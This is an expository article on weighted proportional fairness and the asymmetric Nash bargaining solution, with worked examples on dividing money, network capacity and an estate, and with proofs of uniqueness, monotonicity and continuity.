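# Weighted proportional fairness between two parties: what the weights mean and which bargain they select

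## Feasible divisions, fallback positions and the weighted log objective

Weighted proportional fairness is a rule for dividing something among parties whose claims differ in strength. Each party has a weight, and the rule selects the division with the largest weighted sum of the logarithms of the parties' gains. A party's gain is what it gets beyond what it would have with no agreement. Network engineers use the rule to share a link's capacity among competing data flows. Economists call it the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution and use it to model wage talks between firms and unions or royalty talks between patent holders and manufacturers. With two parties, a single number between 0 and 1 determines both weights.

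Suppose Ruth and Omar have 100 dollars to divide, and each values money linearly: an extra dollar is worth as much to someone who already has 95 as to someone who has 5. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Ruth's weight is 0.6 and Omar's is 0.4. If Ruth takes x dollars, Omar takes 100 − x, and the rule looks for the x that makes

0.6 log x + 0.4 log(100 − x)

as large as possible. One more dollar for Ruth raises the first term at the rate 0.6/x and lowers the second at the rate 0.4/(100 − x). At the best division these rates are equal, so 0.6(100 − x) = 0.4x, which gives x = 60. Ruth gets 60 dollars and Omar gets 40.

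Without the logarithms, the rule would maximise 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), which is 40 + 0.2x, and Ruth would get all 100 dollars even though her weight is only modestly larger. A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so a party with any positive weight always gets something.

The weights match the parties' shares of the money only because both value money linearly. Suppose Omar's satisfaction instead grows with the square root of his dollars, so that each further dollar matters less to him, while Ruth's stays linear. The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm, so Omar's term becomes 0.2 log(100 − x). Ruth then gets $75 and Omar $25, although the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4.

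### Utility, lotteries and the feasible set

The rule therefore divides utility. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) gives the example of a Mr. Smith, who may know that he will get a new Buick tomorrow, or that a coin toss will decide between a Buick and a Cadillac. If Smith's preferences over such prospects meet a few consistency conditions, he has a utility function that gives the coin toss the average of the two cars' utilities. More generally, a prospect that yields A with probability p and B otherwise has utility p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B). The utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive constant, leaves the preferences it describes unchanged.

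Each possible agreement gives party 1 a utility u1 and party 2 a utility u2, so it can be plotted as a point (u1, u2). The feasible set is the set of all points the two parties can reach by agreement. It normally includes the results of lotteries between agreements. If one agreement leads to the point v and another to v′, the parties can agree to carry out the first with probability p and the second otherwise. Each party's utility for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the outcomes, so this lottery gives the point pv + (1 − p)v′. As p goes from 0 to 1, these points trace the straight line segment from v′ to v. The feasible set therefore contains the whole segment between any two of its points, which means it is convex.

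In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash lists each object's value to each of them. The pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. With equal weights, the best trade has Bill giving up everything except the box and receiving everything except the hat, which leaves Bill better off by 12 and Jack by 5. If Bill instead has weight 0.6 and Jack 0.4, Bill should gain more. The change that takes least from Jack for each unit Bill gains is to let Bill keep the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. That trade gives gains of (14, 4), slightly more for Bill than the weighted rule selects. The rule selects (13.2, 4.4), which lies between the two trades, and Bill and Jack can reach it only by a lottery in which Bill keeps the ball with probability 0.6.

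Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give a single indivisible object to one of two people. With equal weights, the Nash solution prescribes a coin flip; with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it prescribes a draw that party 1 wins with probability 0.6. Peitler objects that an arbitrator who values a lottery at the average of its outcomes can never strictly prefer the coin flip to both outcomes, yet the Nash solution ranks it above both. The objection is strong if the rule represents the preferences of a single arbitrator. It is weaker if the rule describes two people bargaining over the odds, since each would rather have the object outright and neither has to prefer the coin flip to winning.

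Peitler also shows that ties can arise when lotteries are not allowed. In one example, each party's utility runs from 0 to 1 and at least one party's utility must be 0.2 or less. The highest product of gains is 0.2, reached at both (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), so the rule with equal weights does not select a single point. A coin flip between the two makes (0.6, 0.6) feasible, with a product of 0.36. Such ties cannot arise in a convex set, because the midpoint of two tied points is also feasible and has a higher product.

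Many feasible points are wasteful. For example, Ruth and Omar could take 50 and 30 dollars and discard the other 20. The frontier, or Pareto frontier, consists of the feasible points at which neither party can gain without the other losing. For the 100 dollars, it is the straight line of pairs that add up to 100. The rule always selects a point on the frontier, because giving one party more without giving the other less raises the objective.

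The disagreement point (d1, d2) gives the utilities the parties get if they fail to agree. A party's gain is its utility from the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point, u1 − d1 or u2 − d2. Utility has no natural zero, so one can measure each party's utility from its own fallback, as Nash did, which makes the disagreement point (0, 0). Ruth and Omar's disagreement point was already (0, 0). If Ruth instead got 20 dollars without a deal and Omar still got nothing, they would be dividing only the remaining 80 dollars. Ruth would get her 20 plus 0.6 of the 80, for a total of 68, and Omar would get 32. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (2020) likewise treats the weights of a patent's licensor and licensee as the numbers that determine how they split the surplus from their deal.

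Ruth's extra eight dollars have nothing to do with her weight, and this gives critics of the rule as a standard of fairness their strongest objection. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, correctly point out that an unfair starting position can produce an unfair outcome even if the bargaining itself is fair. The rule divides the gains and takes the disagreement point as given, so anyone who defends the result as fair must defend the fallback positions separately.

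Some feasible point must also be better for both parties than disagreement. Nash considered only such cases, and Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, include this condition in their definition of a bargaining problem. They also require the feasible set to be compact, meaning that it is bounded and contains its boundary, which guarantees that a best point exists.

### The weighted log objective and the weighted product

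With w as the weight of party 1 and 1 − w as the weight of party 2, the weighted log objective is

w log(u1 − d1) + (1 − w) log(u2 − d2).

Bargaining theorists more often write the rule as a product. The weighted Nash solution is the feasible point that maximises

(u1 − d1)^w × (u2 − d2)^(1 − w).

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and an exponent inside a logarithm comes out in front as a multiplier. The weighted log objective is therefore just the logarithm of the weighted product. A logarithm always rises when its argument rises, so wherever both gains are positive the two formulas rank all divisions in the same order and have the same best point. Ruth and Omar's 100 dollars, with natural logarithms, give these values:

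| Ruth | Omar | Weighted sum of logs | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 3.851 | 47.04 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.912 | 50.00 |
| 60 | 40 | 3.932 | 51.02 |
| 70 | 30 | 3.910 | 49.88 |
| 90 | 10 | 3.621 | 37.37 |

Both columns peak in the same row, and the objective is flat near its peak. An equal split scores only 2 percent below the best division on the weighted product, while an extreme split scores far worse.

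Only the ratio of the weights matters. Multiplying weights of 0.6 and 0.4 by 5 gives 3 and 2 and makes the objective five times as large at every division, so the best division stays the same. Making the weights add up to 1 is a convenience. The units of utility don't matter either, for a similar reason. Doubling every number on Omar's utility scale adds the constant 0.4 log 2 to the objective at every division, so the best division again stays the same. The rule therefore doesn't require comparing Ruth's unit of utility with Omar's.

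The name "proportional fairness" comes from a third way of stating the same thing. A division is weighted proportionally fair if no feasible change from it has a positive weighted sum of percentage changes in the gains. If Ruth and Omar each start with a gain of 50 dollars and one dollar moves to Ruth, her gain rises by 2 percent and his falls by 2 percent. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4, so the equal split is not weighted proportionally fair. If they start at 60 and 40, moving t dollars to Ruth adds 0.6 × t/60 and subtracts 0.4 × t/40. Both terms equal t/100, so the sum is zero for any t.

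A division that passes this test also maximises the weighted log objective. If a gain changes by a fraction r, its logarithm changes by log(1 + r), which is never more than r. So if the weighted sum of the fractions is zero or negative for every feasible change, the change in the objective is zero or negative too. The converse needs a convex feasible set, in which the parties can move a small step towards any other division. For small steps, the change in the logarithm is almost exactly the fractional change, so if moving to some distant division would give a positive weighted sum, a small step towards it raises the objective. The converse can fail without lotteries, as it does in Peitler's set without coin flips. There, (1, 0.2) has the highest product, but a move to (0.2, 1) cuts one party's gain by 80 percent and raises the other's by 400 percent. No division in that set passes the test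 with equal weights.

With equal weights, the rule lies between maximising the total gain, which ignores who receives it, and equalising the gains, which can sacrifice any amount of the total to help the worse-off party. Chen and Hooker place all three on a scale with a parameter α, where α = 0 maximises the total, α = 1 maximises the sum of the logarithms, and α = ∞ maximises the gain of the worst-off party. At α = 1, a party with twice the other's gain can be asked to give up as much as two units so that the other gains one.

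### Two literatures with one maximisation

The bargaining side of this history begins with Nash's 1950 paper, which has no weights. Nash assumed two rational people of equal bargaining skill and showed that a few conditions on a reasonable solution leave only the point with the highest product of gains. Unequal exponents came later, when Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended the theory to incomplete information and arrived at a solution that maximises a generalised Nash product. Anbarci and Sun credit them with proposing the asymmetric solutions, and credit Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, with a much simpler derivation that keeps Nash's conditions except equal treatment of parties in symmetric positions. The product form is still used. Vohra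 and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, maximise a possibly weighted product of payoffs net of disagreement payoffs in settings where whole groups also have outside options.

Engineers came to the rule through the problem of how many senders should share the links of a network when each must choose a sending rate without knowing how many others there are. Frank Kelly, a mathematician at Cambridge, introduced proportional fairness in 1997 as a criterion for sharing the network's capacity. In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) analysed simple procedures by which senders raise and lower their rates, and showed that these settle at a proportionally fair allocation. On one link with 100 units of capacity and two flows with weights 0.6 and 0.4, the flows receive 60 and 40 units, the same split as for the dollars.

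Yaïche, Mazumdar and Rosenberg (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Bandwidth Allocation and Pricing in Broadband Networks*, showed that Kelly's proportional fairness is a Nash bargaining solution. Mazumdar and other colleagues had already proposed Nash's solution for data networks. In the 2000 paper, the disagreement point is the minimum rate that the network guarantees to each user, and the users bargain over the capacity above it. If one of the two flows on the 100-unit link had a guarantee of 20 and the other had none, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give them 68 and 32, the same figures as for Ruth with her fallback of 20 dollars.

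The same formula can be applied to rates or to utilities. Yaïche and colleagues use rates because, they argue, engineers know users' utility functions only qualitatively. A bargaining theorist would use utilities. Unless utility is proportional to the rate, the two approaches can give different divisions from the same weights, as in the 75–25 example with Omar's square-root utility.

The two fields also attach different meanings to the weights. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) uses the language of both, describing the weighted rule at α = 1 as asymmetric Nash bargaining, with the weights as the players' bargaining powers. In *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, Kelly (2003) notes that a user's weight can also be read as the amount that user is willing to pay. He adds that the flows' shares of scarce resources are proportional to their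 weights only at α = 1, the logarithmic case.

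## How a pair of weights picks one division

If the feasible set is convex and both weights are positive, the weighted log objective has exactly one maximiser. A continuous function always has a maximum on a compact set, but the logarithm is undefined at a gain of zero. Because the feasible set is bounded, neither party's gain can grow large enough to make up for the other's falling towards zero, so no division that leaves either party with less than some small positive gain can be the best. The remaining divisions still form a compact set on which the objective is continuous, so a maximiser exists.

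No second division can tie with the best one, because the division halfway between them would score higher than both. The halfway division gives each party the average of its gains from the two tied divisions. The logarithm is strictly concave, meaning that for any two different positive numbers, the logarithm of the average is higher than the average of the logarithms. For example, the log of 50 is 3.912, while the average of log 40 and log 60 is 3.892. At least one party's gains must differ between the tied divisions, and that party has a positive weight, so the score goes up. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023), which studies how much total utility fair rules give up, uses the same property to show that its maximiser is unique.

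The argument needs both weights to be positive. With w = 1, party 2's outcome has no effect on the objective, so every division that gives party 1 its maximum is optimal, including divisions where party 2 could get more without making party 1 worse off.

### Sets without a single best division

Without the conditions on the feasible set, a pair of weights may not pick one division, as an example from radio engineering shows. In Boche, Schubert and Stanczak's *Proportionally Fair Resource Allocation for Wireless Networks*, the quality of a link is the ratio of its signal power to the interference it receives. Take two links that disturb only each other, with no background noise. If the first link doubles its power, its ratio doubles and the other's halves, so the product of the two ratios never changes. With equal weights, every power setting is equally good. With unequal weights, no setting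 is best, because raising the power of the link with the larger weight always increases the objective. The feasible set here is unbounded and its frontier bows inwards. Boche and colleagues combine two such pairs into a four-link example, in which the objective has a finite upper limit only if the two links in each pair have equal weights. They also describe three links for which equal weights give an upper limit that no power setting reaches, although some other weights do have a best setting.

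The weights can also fail to pick a single division when the set is bounded but not convex. Qin, Shi and Tan (2009), in *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution*, consider a frontier made of two straight segments, from (1, 0) to (0.3, 0.2) and from there to (0, 1). At w ≈ 0.5609, the weighted product reaches its maximum at two points, roughly (0.561, 0.125) and (0.210, 0.439). If the parties can use lotteries, the frontier becomes the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the rule selects (0.561, 0.439), which gives each party the higher of its payoffs at the two tied points.

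Convexity is sufficient for a unique maximiser but not necessary. In *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems* (2015), Qin, Shi and Tan prove that a set has exactly one maximiser for every pair of positive weights if and only if its frontier, plotted in the logarithms of the gains, bows outwards with no sloping straight stretches. The objective is a weighted sum of these logarithms, so its lines of equal score are straight in this plot. Taking logarithms bends a frontier outwards, so every convex set meets the condition, as do some non-convex sets.

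Their main example is a pair of firms that sell the same product and agree on a price and on how much each will produce. One of the firms can make the product more cheaply, and the firms cannot pay each other directly. With a demand of 20 − p at price p and unit costs of 0 and 10, the most the cheaper firm can earn when the other earns y is

100 − y − 3(5y)^(2/3).

This frontier bows inwards because every sale by the higher-cost firm wastes money, but it still has a single best point for each pair of weights. With equal weights and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the firms earn about 42.4 and 11.9. A coin toss for the whole market would give them 50 and 12.5 on average, which is better for both. Qin and colleagues doubt that such lotteries are always realistic, since the loser has good reason to dispute the deal afterwards. That worry is fair when two firms make one large bargain, but much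 less serious when the parties bargain often and the draws even out.

### The condition at the best division

Suppose the frontier is a smooth curve u2 = g(u1), where g(u1) is the most that party 2 can get when party 1 gets u1. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the objective along the frontier is

w log u1 + (1 − w) log g(u1).

At the maximum its derivative is zero, so w/u1 + (1 − w) g′(u1)/g(u1) = 0. Rearranging gives

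w/(1 − w) = −u1 g′(u1)/g(u1).

The right-hand side is an elasticity, the percentage by which party 2's gain falls for each one per cent rise in party 1's gain. A one per cent rise in party 1's gain is 0.01 u1, which lowers party 2's gain by about 0.01 u1 times the steepness of the frontier. Dividing that loss by g(u1) turns it into a percentage. At the best division, the ratio of the weights equals this elasticity. With w = 0.75 the ratio is 3, so shifting the division in party 1's favour is an improvement until another one per cent for party 1 would reduce party 2's gain by three per cent.

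On the line u1 + u2 = 1, a one per cent gain for party 1 takes u1/(1 − u1) per cent from party 2. This percentage is a third at u1 = 0.25, one at u1 = 0.5 and three at u1 = 0.75. The chosen division is where it equals the ratio of party 1's weight to party 2's, so weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give party 1 three quarters. On any outward-bowing frontier, the percentage keeps rising as party 1's gain rises, because one per cent of that gain becomes a larger amount, the frontier gets no flatter and party 2 has less left to lose. The percentage therefore equals a given ratio of weights at most once. At a kink in the frontier, the percentage jumps, so a range of weights leads to the same division.

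The condition also has a geometric form. In *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining*, Matveenko draws the tangent to the frontier at the chosen point and extends it to both axes. If it meets party 1's axis at A and party 2's axis at B, the chosen point is the average of those two points, weighted by the parties' weights, so party 1 gets w × A and party 2 gets (1 − w) × B. With equal weights, the chosen point is the midpoint of the segment between the axes.

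The split of 100 dollars illustrates a rule that holds for any smooth frontier. Ruth and Omar's frontier is a straight line, so each of them gets a share of the maximum equal to their weight. On a curved frontier, the same shares apply to the tangent line, which approximates the frontier near the point where they touch. The rule picks the point where each party gets their weight times the most they could get along that line.

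### The proportional-fairness inequality

Call the best division (v1, v2). The optimality condition gives the slope of the tangent there, which is −(w/(1 − w)) × (v2/v1). A convex set lies entirely on one side of its tangent, so every feasible division (u1, u2) satisfies

u2 − v2 ≤ −(w/(1 − w)) (v2/v1) (u1 − v1).

Dividing by v2, multiplying by 1 − w and moving everything to the left gives

w (u1 − v1)/v1 + (1 − w) (u2 − v2)/v2 ≤ 0.

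Each fraction is the percentage change in one party's gain when the parties move from the best division to the other one. The weighted sum of these changes is never positive, and this property is called weighted proportional fairness. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021), which applies bargaining theory to learning by trial and error across several groups, states this inequality for utility gains with equal weights and treats "Nash solution" and "proportionally fair" as two names for the same point.

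The inequality can rule out a proposed division without finding the optimal one. For example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) on the line u1 + u2 = 1 raises party 1's gain by 20 per cent and cuts party 2's by 20 per cent. With w = 0.75, the weighted sum of these changes is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = +0.1. The sum is positive, so the equal split is not optimal.

A positive score shows that a small enough step in that direction improves on the starting point, but a large move can still end somewhere worse. From (0.5, 0.5), a move to (0.98, 0.02) scores 0.75 × 0.96 − 0.25 × 0.96 = +0.48, far more than the move to (0.6, 0.4). Yet it lowers the objective by 0.30, because it leaves party 2 with almost nothing, while the smaller move raises the objective by 0.08. Percentage changes measured from the starting point understate how much the objective falls when a party loses nearly everything.

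No move can raise the objective by more than its score, so the highest score of any feasible move limits the possible improvement. From (0.5, 0.5), the highest score is 0.5, for giving everything to party 1. The best division is therefore at most 0.5 better on the log objective, and the actual improvement is 0.13. Someone searching for the best division by trial and error can use this limit to decide when to stop.

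Adding 1 to both sides of the inequality gives another form of it:

w u1/v1 + (1 − w) u2/v2 ≤ 1.

Every feasible division lies on or below this line, which touches the feasible set at the best division. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* uses the equal-weight version to find how much total utility proportional fairness can sacrifice. It expands the feasible set to include everything on or below the line, while keeping the cap on each party's utility. The proportionally fair division stays the same and the highest possible total cannot fall, so the gap between their totals cannot shrink. The worst case must therefore be among these simpler sets.

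### A worked example: the quarter circle

Suppose two people divide one unit of money, and each person's utility is the square root of the amount they get. Each person's squared utility is then their amount of money, so the frontier is the quarter circle u1² + u2² = 1, with both utilities positive.

Here g(u1) = √(1 − u1²), and its slope is −u1/u2. The percentage that party 2 loses for each one per cent that party 1 gains is u1²/u2². Setting this equal to w/(1 − w) and using the fact that the squares add up to 1 gives

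u1 = √w and u2 = √(1 − w).

With equal weights, each party gets a utility of 0.707. With w = 0.36, party 1 gets 0.6 and party 2 gets 0.8. Party 1's share of the money is always exactly w. Earlier, when only Omar's utility was a square root, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 moved the split from 60–40 to 75–25. When both utilities are square roots, both logarithms are halved, so the ratio of the two terms is the same as with linear utilities and the split returns to 60–40.

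On the quarter-circle frontier, the weaker party gets a much larger share of its maximum utility than its weight. At w = 0.1, party 1 gets 0.316 of its maximum utility, compared with 0.1 on a straight frontier. The quarter circle is almost flat where party 1's utility is low, so party 1 can gain a lot there while party 2 loses very little, and the rule therefore selects a point with more utility for party 1.

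### From a division back to its weights

The optimality condition can also start from a division and find the weights. Take a point (u1, u2) on the frontier and the normal there, meaning the direction (n1, n2) perpendicular to the tangent and pointing out of the feasible set. Along the frontier, party 2 gives up n1/n2 units of utility for each unit that party 1 gains, so the slope is −n1/n2. Putting this into the condition gives w/(1 − w) = u1 n1/(u2 n2), and therefore

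w = u1 n1/(u1 n1 + u2 n2).

Each party's weight is proportional to its utility times its component of the normal to the frontier. On a circle centered at the origin, the normal at (u1, u2) is in the direction (u1, u2). At (0.6, 0.8) the products are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They sum to 1, so the first party's weight is w = 0.36, which agrees with the formula u1 = √w.

The weights depend on the slope of the frontier as well as on the division. The point (0.6, 0.8) also lies on the straight frontier u1 + u2 = 1.4, where the normal is (1, 1), so w = 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. Party 1's weight is higher there because party 2 would lose a full unit for each extra unit party 1 gained, compared with three quarters of a unit on the circle. Changing the units of utility does not change the weights. Doubling party 2's utilities, for example, moves the point on the circle to (0.6, 1.6) and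 changes the normal to (0.6, 0.4), but the products are still 0.36 and 0.64.

If the feasible set is convex, any frontier point at which both parties gain is the best division for some pair of weights. Such a point always has a line through it with the whole set on one side, and the line's normal gives the weights. Any such bargain therefore fits the rule in hindsight, whatever process produced it. One of the weights may be zero, though. Suppose the feasible set is a disc of radius 1 centred at (1, 1). At (2, 1) the tangent is vertical and its normal is (1, 0), so the formula gives party 1 a weight of 1 and party 2 a weight of 0, even though party 2 has a gain of 1. No pair of positive weights leads to exactly that point, although weights close to 1 and 0 lead to points near it. On a smooth, outward-bowing frontier that runs from one axis to the other, as in Matveenko's version of the result,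 the weights are always positive.

### Linear welfare weights

Many economists describe a choice between parties with a plain weighted sum of utilities, λ1 u1 + λ2 u2. The numbers λ1 and λ2 are the linear welfare weights, and they are not the same numbers as w and 1 − w. The line through the best division connects the two. Every feasible division satisfies w u1/v1 + (1 − w) u2/v2 ≤ 1, and the best division reaches 1. The best division therefore also maximises a plain weighted sum, with linear welfare weights proportional to

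w/v1 and (1 − w)/v2.

For Ruth and Omar's 60–40 split these are 0.6/60 and 0.4/40, which are equal. They are equal for every w, since the frontier is always the same straight line with the same normal. Someone who looked only at the linear welfare weights would conclude that Ruth and Omar count equally, and would have no way to tell 60–40 from 90–10. The plain sum is the same for every split of the 100 dollars, so the linear welfare weights are consistent with the chosen split without being able to pick it out. On a strictly curved frontier they do pick out a single point, but they differ from the log weights there too:

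| w | Division on the line | Party 1's linear weight on the line | Division on the quarter circle | Party 1's linear weight on the quarter circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.50 | (0.316, 0.949) | 0.25 |
| 0.36 | (0.36, 0.64) | 0.50 | (0.600, 0.800) | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.50 | (0.949, 0.316) | 0.75 |

Linear welfare weights also depend on the units of utility. In the table, each pair is scaled to add up to 1, but the weights in this example are unscaled. When Omar's utility was the square root of his dollars, he got 25 dollars and a utility of 5, and Ruth got a utility of 75. Their linear welfare weights are 0.4/5 = 0.08 and 0.6/75 = 0.008, so Omar's is ten times Ruth's although his log weight is smaller. If Omar's utility scale ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, his utility would be 50 and both linear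 welfare weights would be 0.008, but the division would be the same.

In practice, w can stay the same from one bargain to the next, while the linear welfare weights depend on the outcome. In Kelly's network version, a flow's equilibrium rate equals its weight divided by the price per unit of flow along its route. On the link with 100 units of capacity, the price is therefore 0.6/60 = 0.01 for one flow and 0.4/40 = 0.01 for the other. This is a shadow price, roughly how much the objective would rise if the link had one more unit of capacity. If the capacity doubles, both rates double and the price halves to 0.005, while the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

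The same weights can give different divisions when applied to utilities instead of their logs. On the quarter circle, maximising 0.36 u1 + 0.64 u2 gives (0.490, 0.872), while the weighted log rule gives (0.6, 0.8). Linear weights that stay the same across bargains define a rule of their own. Peitler uses weights on the parties' utilities to represent bargaining power in a relative utilitarian solution, which adds up utilities after putting each party's on a common scale. This removes the dependence on units, but on a straight frontier the party with the larger weight still gets everything. Both readings of "bargaining power" are legitimate, but a weight of 0.6 has a different meaning in each, and carrying the number over from one rule to the other changes the division.

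Matveenko traces the link between the two kinds of weights to the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed in 1969 that an outcome is acceptable only if some rescaling of the parties' utilities makes it both equal and total-maximising. In a two-party bargain, that condition leads to the equal-weight Nash solution. With unequal bargaining powers, one set of scaling factors can no longer make the outcome both equal and total-maximising. At (0.6, 0.8) on the quarter circle, the factors that equalise the parties' utilities are 1/0.6 and 1/0.8. Matveenko multiplies these by the bargaining powers, 0.36 and 0.64, to get the linear welfare weights, 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 and 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. With these weights, party 1's share of the weighted total is 0.36 and party 2's is 0.64.

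Finding the linear welfare weights can be hard without first solving the log problem. Matveenko considers a society that starts with some linear weights and picks the frontier division at which the weighted utilities are in the ratio of the bargaining powers. It then takes new linear weights from the slope of the frontier at that division and repeats the process. For example, the society might start with equal linear weights on the quarter circle with w = 0.36. The first division has u1/u2 = 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625, and the slope there gives linear weights in the same ratio. The second division has u1/u2 = 1, which gives equal linear weights again. The process therefore alternates between (0.490, 0.872) and (0.707, 0.707) and never reaches the weighted proportionally fair division, (0.6, 0.8).

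The quarter circle is a borderline case. For frontiers of the form u1^p + u2^p = 1 with p between 1 and 2, which bow outwards less than the circle, Matveenko's condition implies that the process settles at the weighted Nash solution if it starts close enough. For p above 2, the process moves away from that solution. The log objective avoids this problem because its weights stay fixed as the division changes.

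## How the division changes as the weights change

Raising a party's weight never lowers that party's utility under the weighted log rule, and it never raises the other party's. The proof compares two weights for party 1, w and a larger w′. Let (a1, a2) be a best division at w and (b1, b2) a best division at w′, with the disagreement point at (0, 0) and all four gains positive. Each division scores at least as high as the other at its own weight, so

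w log a1 + (1 − w) log a2 ≥ w log b1 + (1 − w) log b2

w′ log b1 + (1 − w′) log b2 ≥ w′ log a1 + (1 − w′) log a2.

Adding the two inequalities and collecting terms gives

(w′ − w) [log(b1/b2) − log(a1/a2)] ≥ 0.

Since w′ is larger than w, the ratio b1/b2 is at least as large as a1/a2. Suppose party 1 did worse at the higher weight, so that b1 < a1. Then b2 would also have to be smaller than a2, because otherwise the ratio would have fallen. Both parties would then prefer (a1, a2), so (b1, b2) could not have the highest score. Therefore b1 is at least a1, and the same reasoning with the parties swapped shows that b2 is at most a2.

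The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the feasible set, so the result holds even without lotteries. It also holds when several divisions tie for best at one of the weights, whichever of them the parties choose.

In *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division*, Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2021) prove that raising a party's weight never lowers its utility, for any number of parties, when items can't be split. If one party's weight rises by δ and the others stay the same, the score of every division changes by δ times the logarithm of that party's utility. This adds more to divisions that give the party more, so the old best division still beats every division that gives the party less. Some reasonable-looking procedures lack this property. Chakraborty and colleagues study several in which parties take turns picking items and heavier parties get more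 turns. With three parties, a heavier weight can give a party an earlier turn but a worse set of items.

### The highest score as a function of the weight

For any fixed division, the weighted log objective w log u1 + (1 − w) log u2 is a straight line in w with slope log(u1/u2). Let V(w) be the highest value of this objective at weight w. V is the maximum of these lines, so it is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as w rises.

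Where only one division is best, the slope of V is the slope of that division's line, log(u1/u2). The best division usually changes with w, but a small move away from it has almost no effect on the score, so the change in division adds nothing to the slope. Because V is convex, its slope never falls as w rises, so u1/u2 never falls either, as the first half of the earlier proof also showed.

V also measures the loss from using the wrong weight. When Ruth and Omar divide 100 dollars, the best division gives Ruth 100w dollars, and V(w) is log 100 + w log w + (1 − w) log(1 − w). Suppose they settle on 60–40 and then agree that Ruth's weight should have been 0.7. At the new weight, the 60–40 division scores 3.973, while the best division, 70–30, scores 3.994. The gap of about 0.02 means that the old division's weighted product is about 2 per cent below the best one. For small errors the gap grows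 with the square of the error, because the line for the old division is tangent to V at the old weight.

### Why a convex set rules out jumps

If the feasible set is convex, the division changes continuously with the weight w between 0 and 1. Each party's utility moves in only one direction as w rises, so the division approaches one limit as w nears a given weight from below and another as it nears from above. The score varies continuously with both the weight and the division, so both limits are best divisions at that weight. A convex set has only one best division for each pair of positive weights, so the two limits must be the same point.

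Megiddo and Vazirani (2007), in *Continuity Properties of Equilibrium Prices and Allocations in Linear Fisher Markets*, use a similar argument for any number of parties dividing several goods. They also let the parties' valuations change, and the utilities still move continuously. Continuity matters to them because without it, a small error in measuring the weights could lead to an entirely different prediction.

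The allocation of goods can still change abruptly when valuations change. In an example from Megiddo and Vazirani, two parties with equal weights divide two goods. Party 1 values each good at 1, and party 2 values the first good at 1 and the second at slightly less. Party 2 gets the first good and party 1 gets the second. If party 2's value for the second good rises to slightly more than 1, the parties swap goods, although each party's utility barely changes.

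Convexity also limits how fast the division can move. Let s be the steepness of the frontier at the best division, the amount party 2 gives up for each extra unit party 1 gets. The optimality condition then says that

w/(1 − w) = s × u1/u2.

On a convex set, the frontier's steepness s never falls as party 1's utility rises, so if the ratio of party 1's weight to party 2's doubles, the ratio of their gains can at most double. On a straight frontier it exactly doubles. On the quarter circle u1² + u2² = 1 it grows by a factor of √2, because the frontier gets steeper as party 1's utility rises. At a kink, the division may not move at all, because the change in steepness can fully offset the change in weights.

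For smooth frontiers, Gerchak (2015), in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, derives the rate of change itself. If c is the rate at which the steepness grows as u1 rises, party 1's utility grows per unit of weight at the rate

(u2 + s u1) / (s + (1 − w) c u1).

On Ruth and Omar's frontier, s is 1 and c is 0, so the rate is u1 + u2 = 100, and each extra 0.01 of weight gives Ruth one more dollar. On the quarter circle, the rate is 1/(2√w), which is 0.83 at w = 0.36 and grows without bound as w approaches 0. Raising a party's weight from 0 to 0.01 on the quarter circle raises its utility from 0 to a tenth of its maximum, although the ratio of gains stays within the limit above.

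### An estate of three items

Suppose two heirs, A and B, must divide an estate that consists of a field, a block of shares and a stock of wine. They can split each item in any proportion, and half of an item is worth half as much as the whole. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

| Item | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 60 | 20 |
| Shares | 30 | 30 |
| Wine | 10 | 50 |

We can trace the frontier by starting with B holding everything, at (0, 100), and giving items to A in order of how much B loses for each unit A gains, smallest first. The field goes first, since A values it three times as much as B does, and this leads to (60, 80). Giving A the shares next leads to (90, 50), and giving A the wine last leads to (100, 0). The frontier consists of three straight edges between these four corners. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (Vazirani, 2009) uses the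 same ordering to solve such problems and shows that the heirs never need to split more than one item.

When the bargain falls on an edge, each party gets its weight times the most it could get along the line through that edge. On the middle edge the two utilities add up to 140, so A gets 140w and B gets 140(1 − w). Equal weights give (70, 70), where A holds the field and a third of the shares. A weight of w = 0.6 gives (84, 56), where A holds the field and four fifths of the shares.

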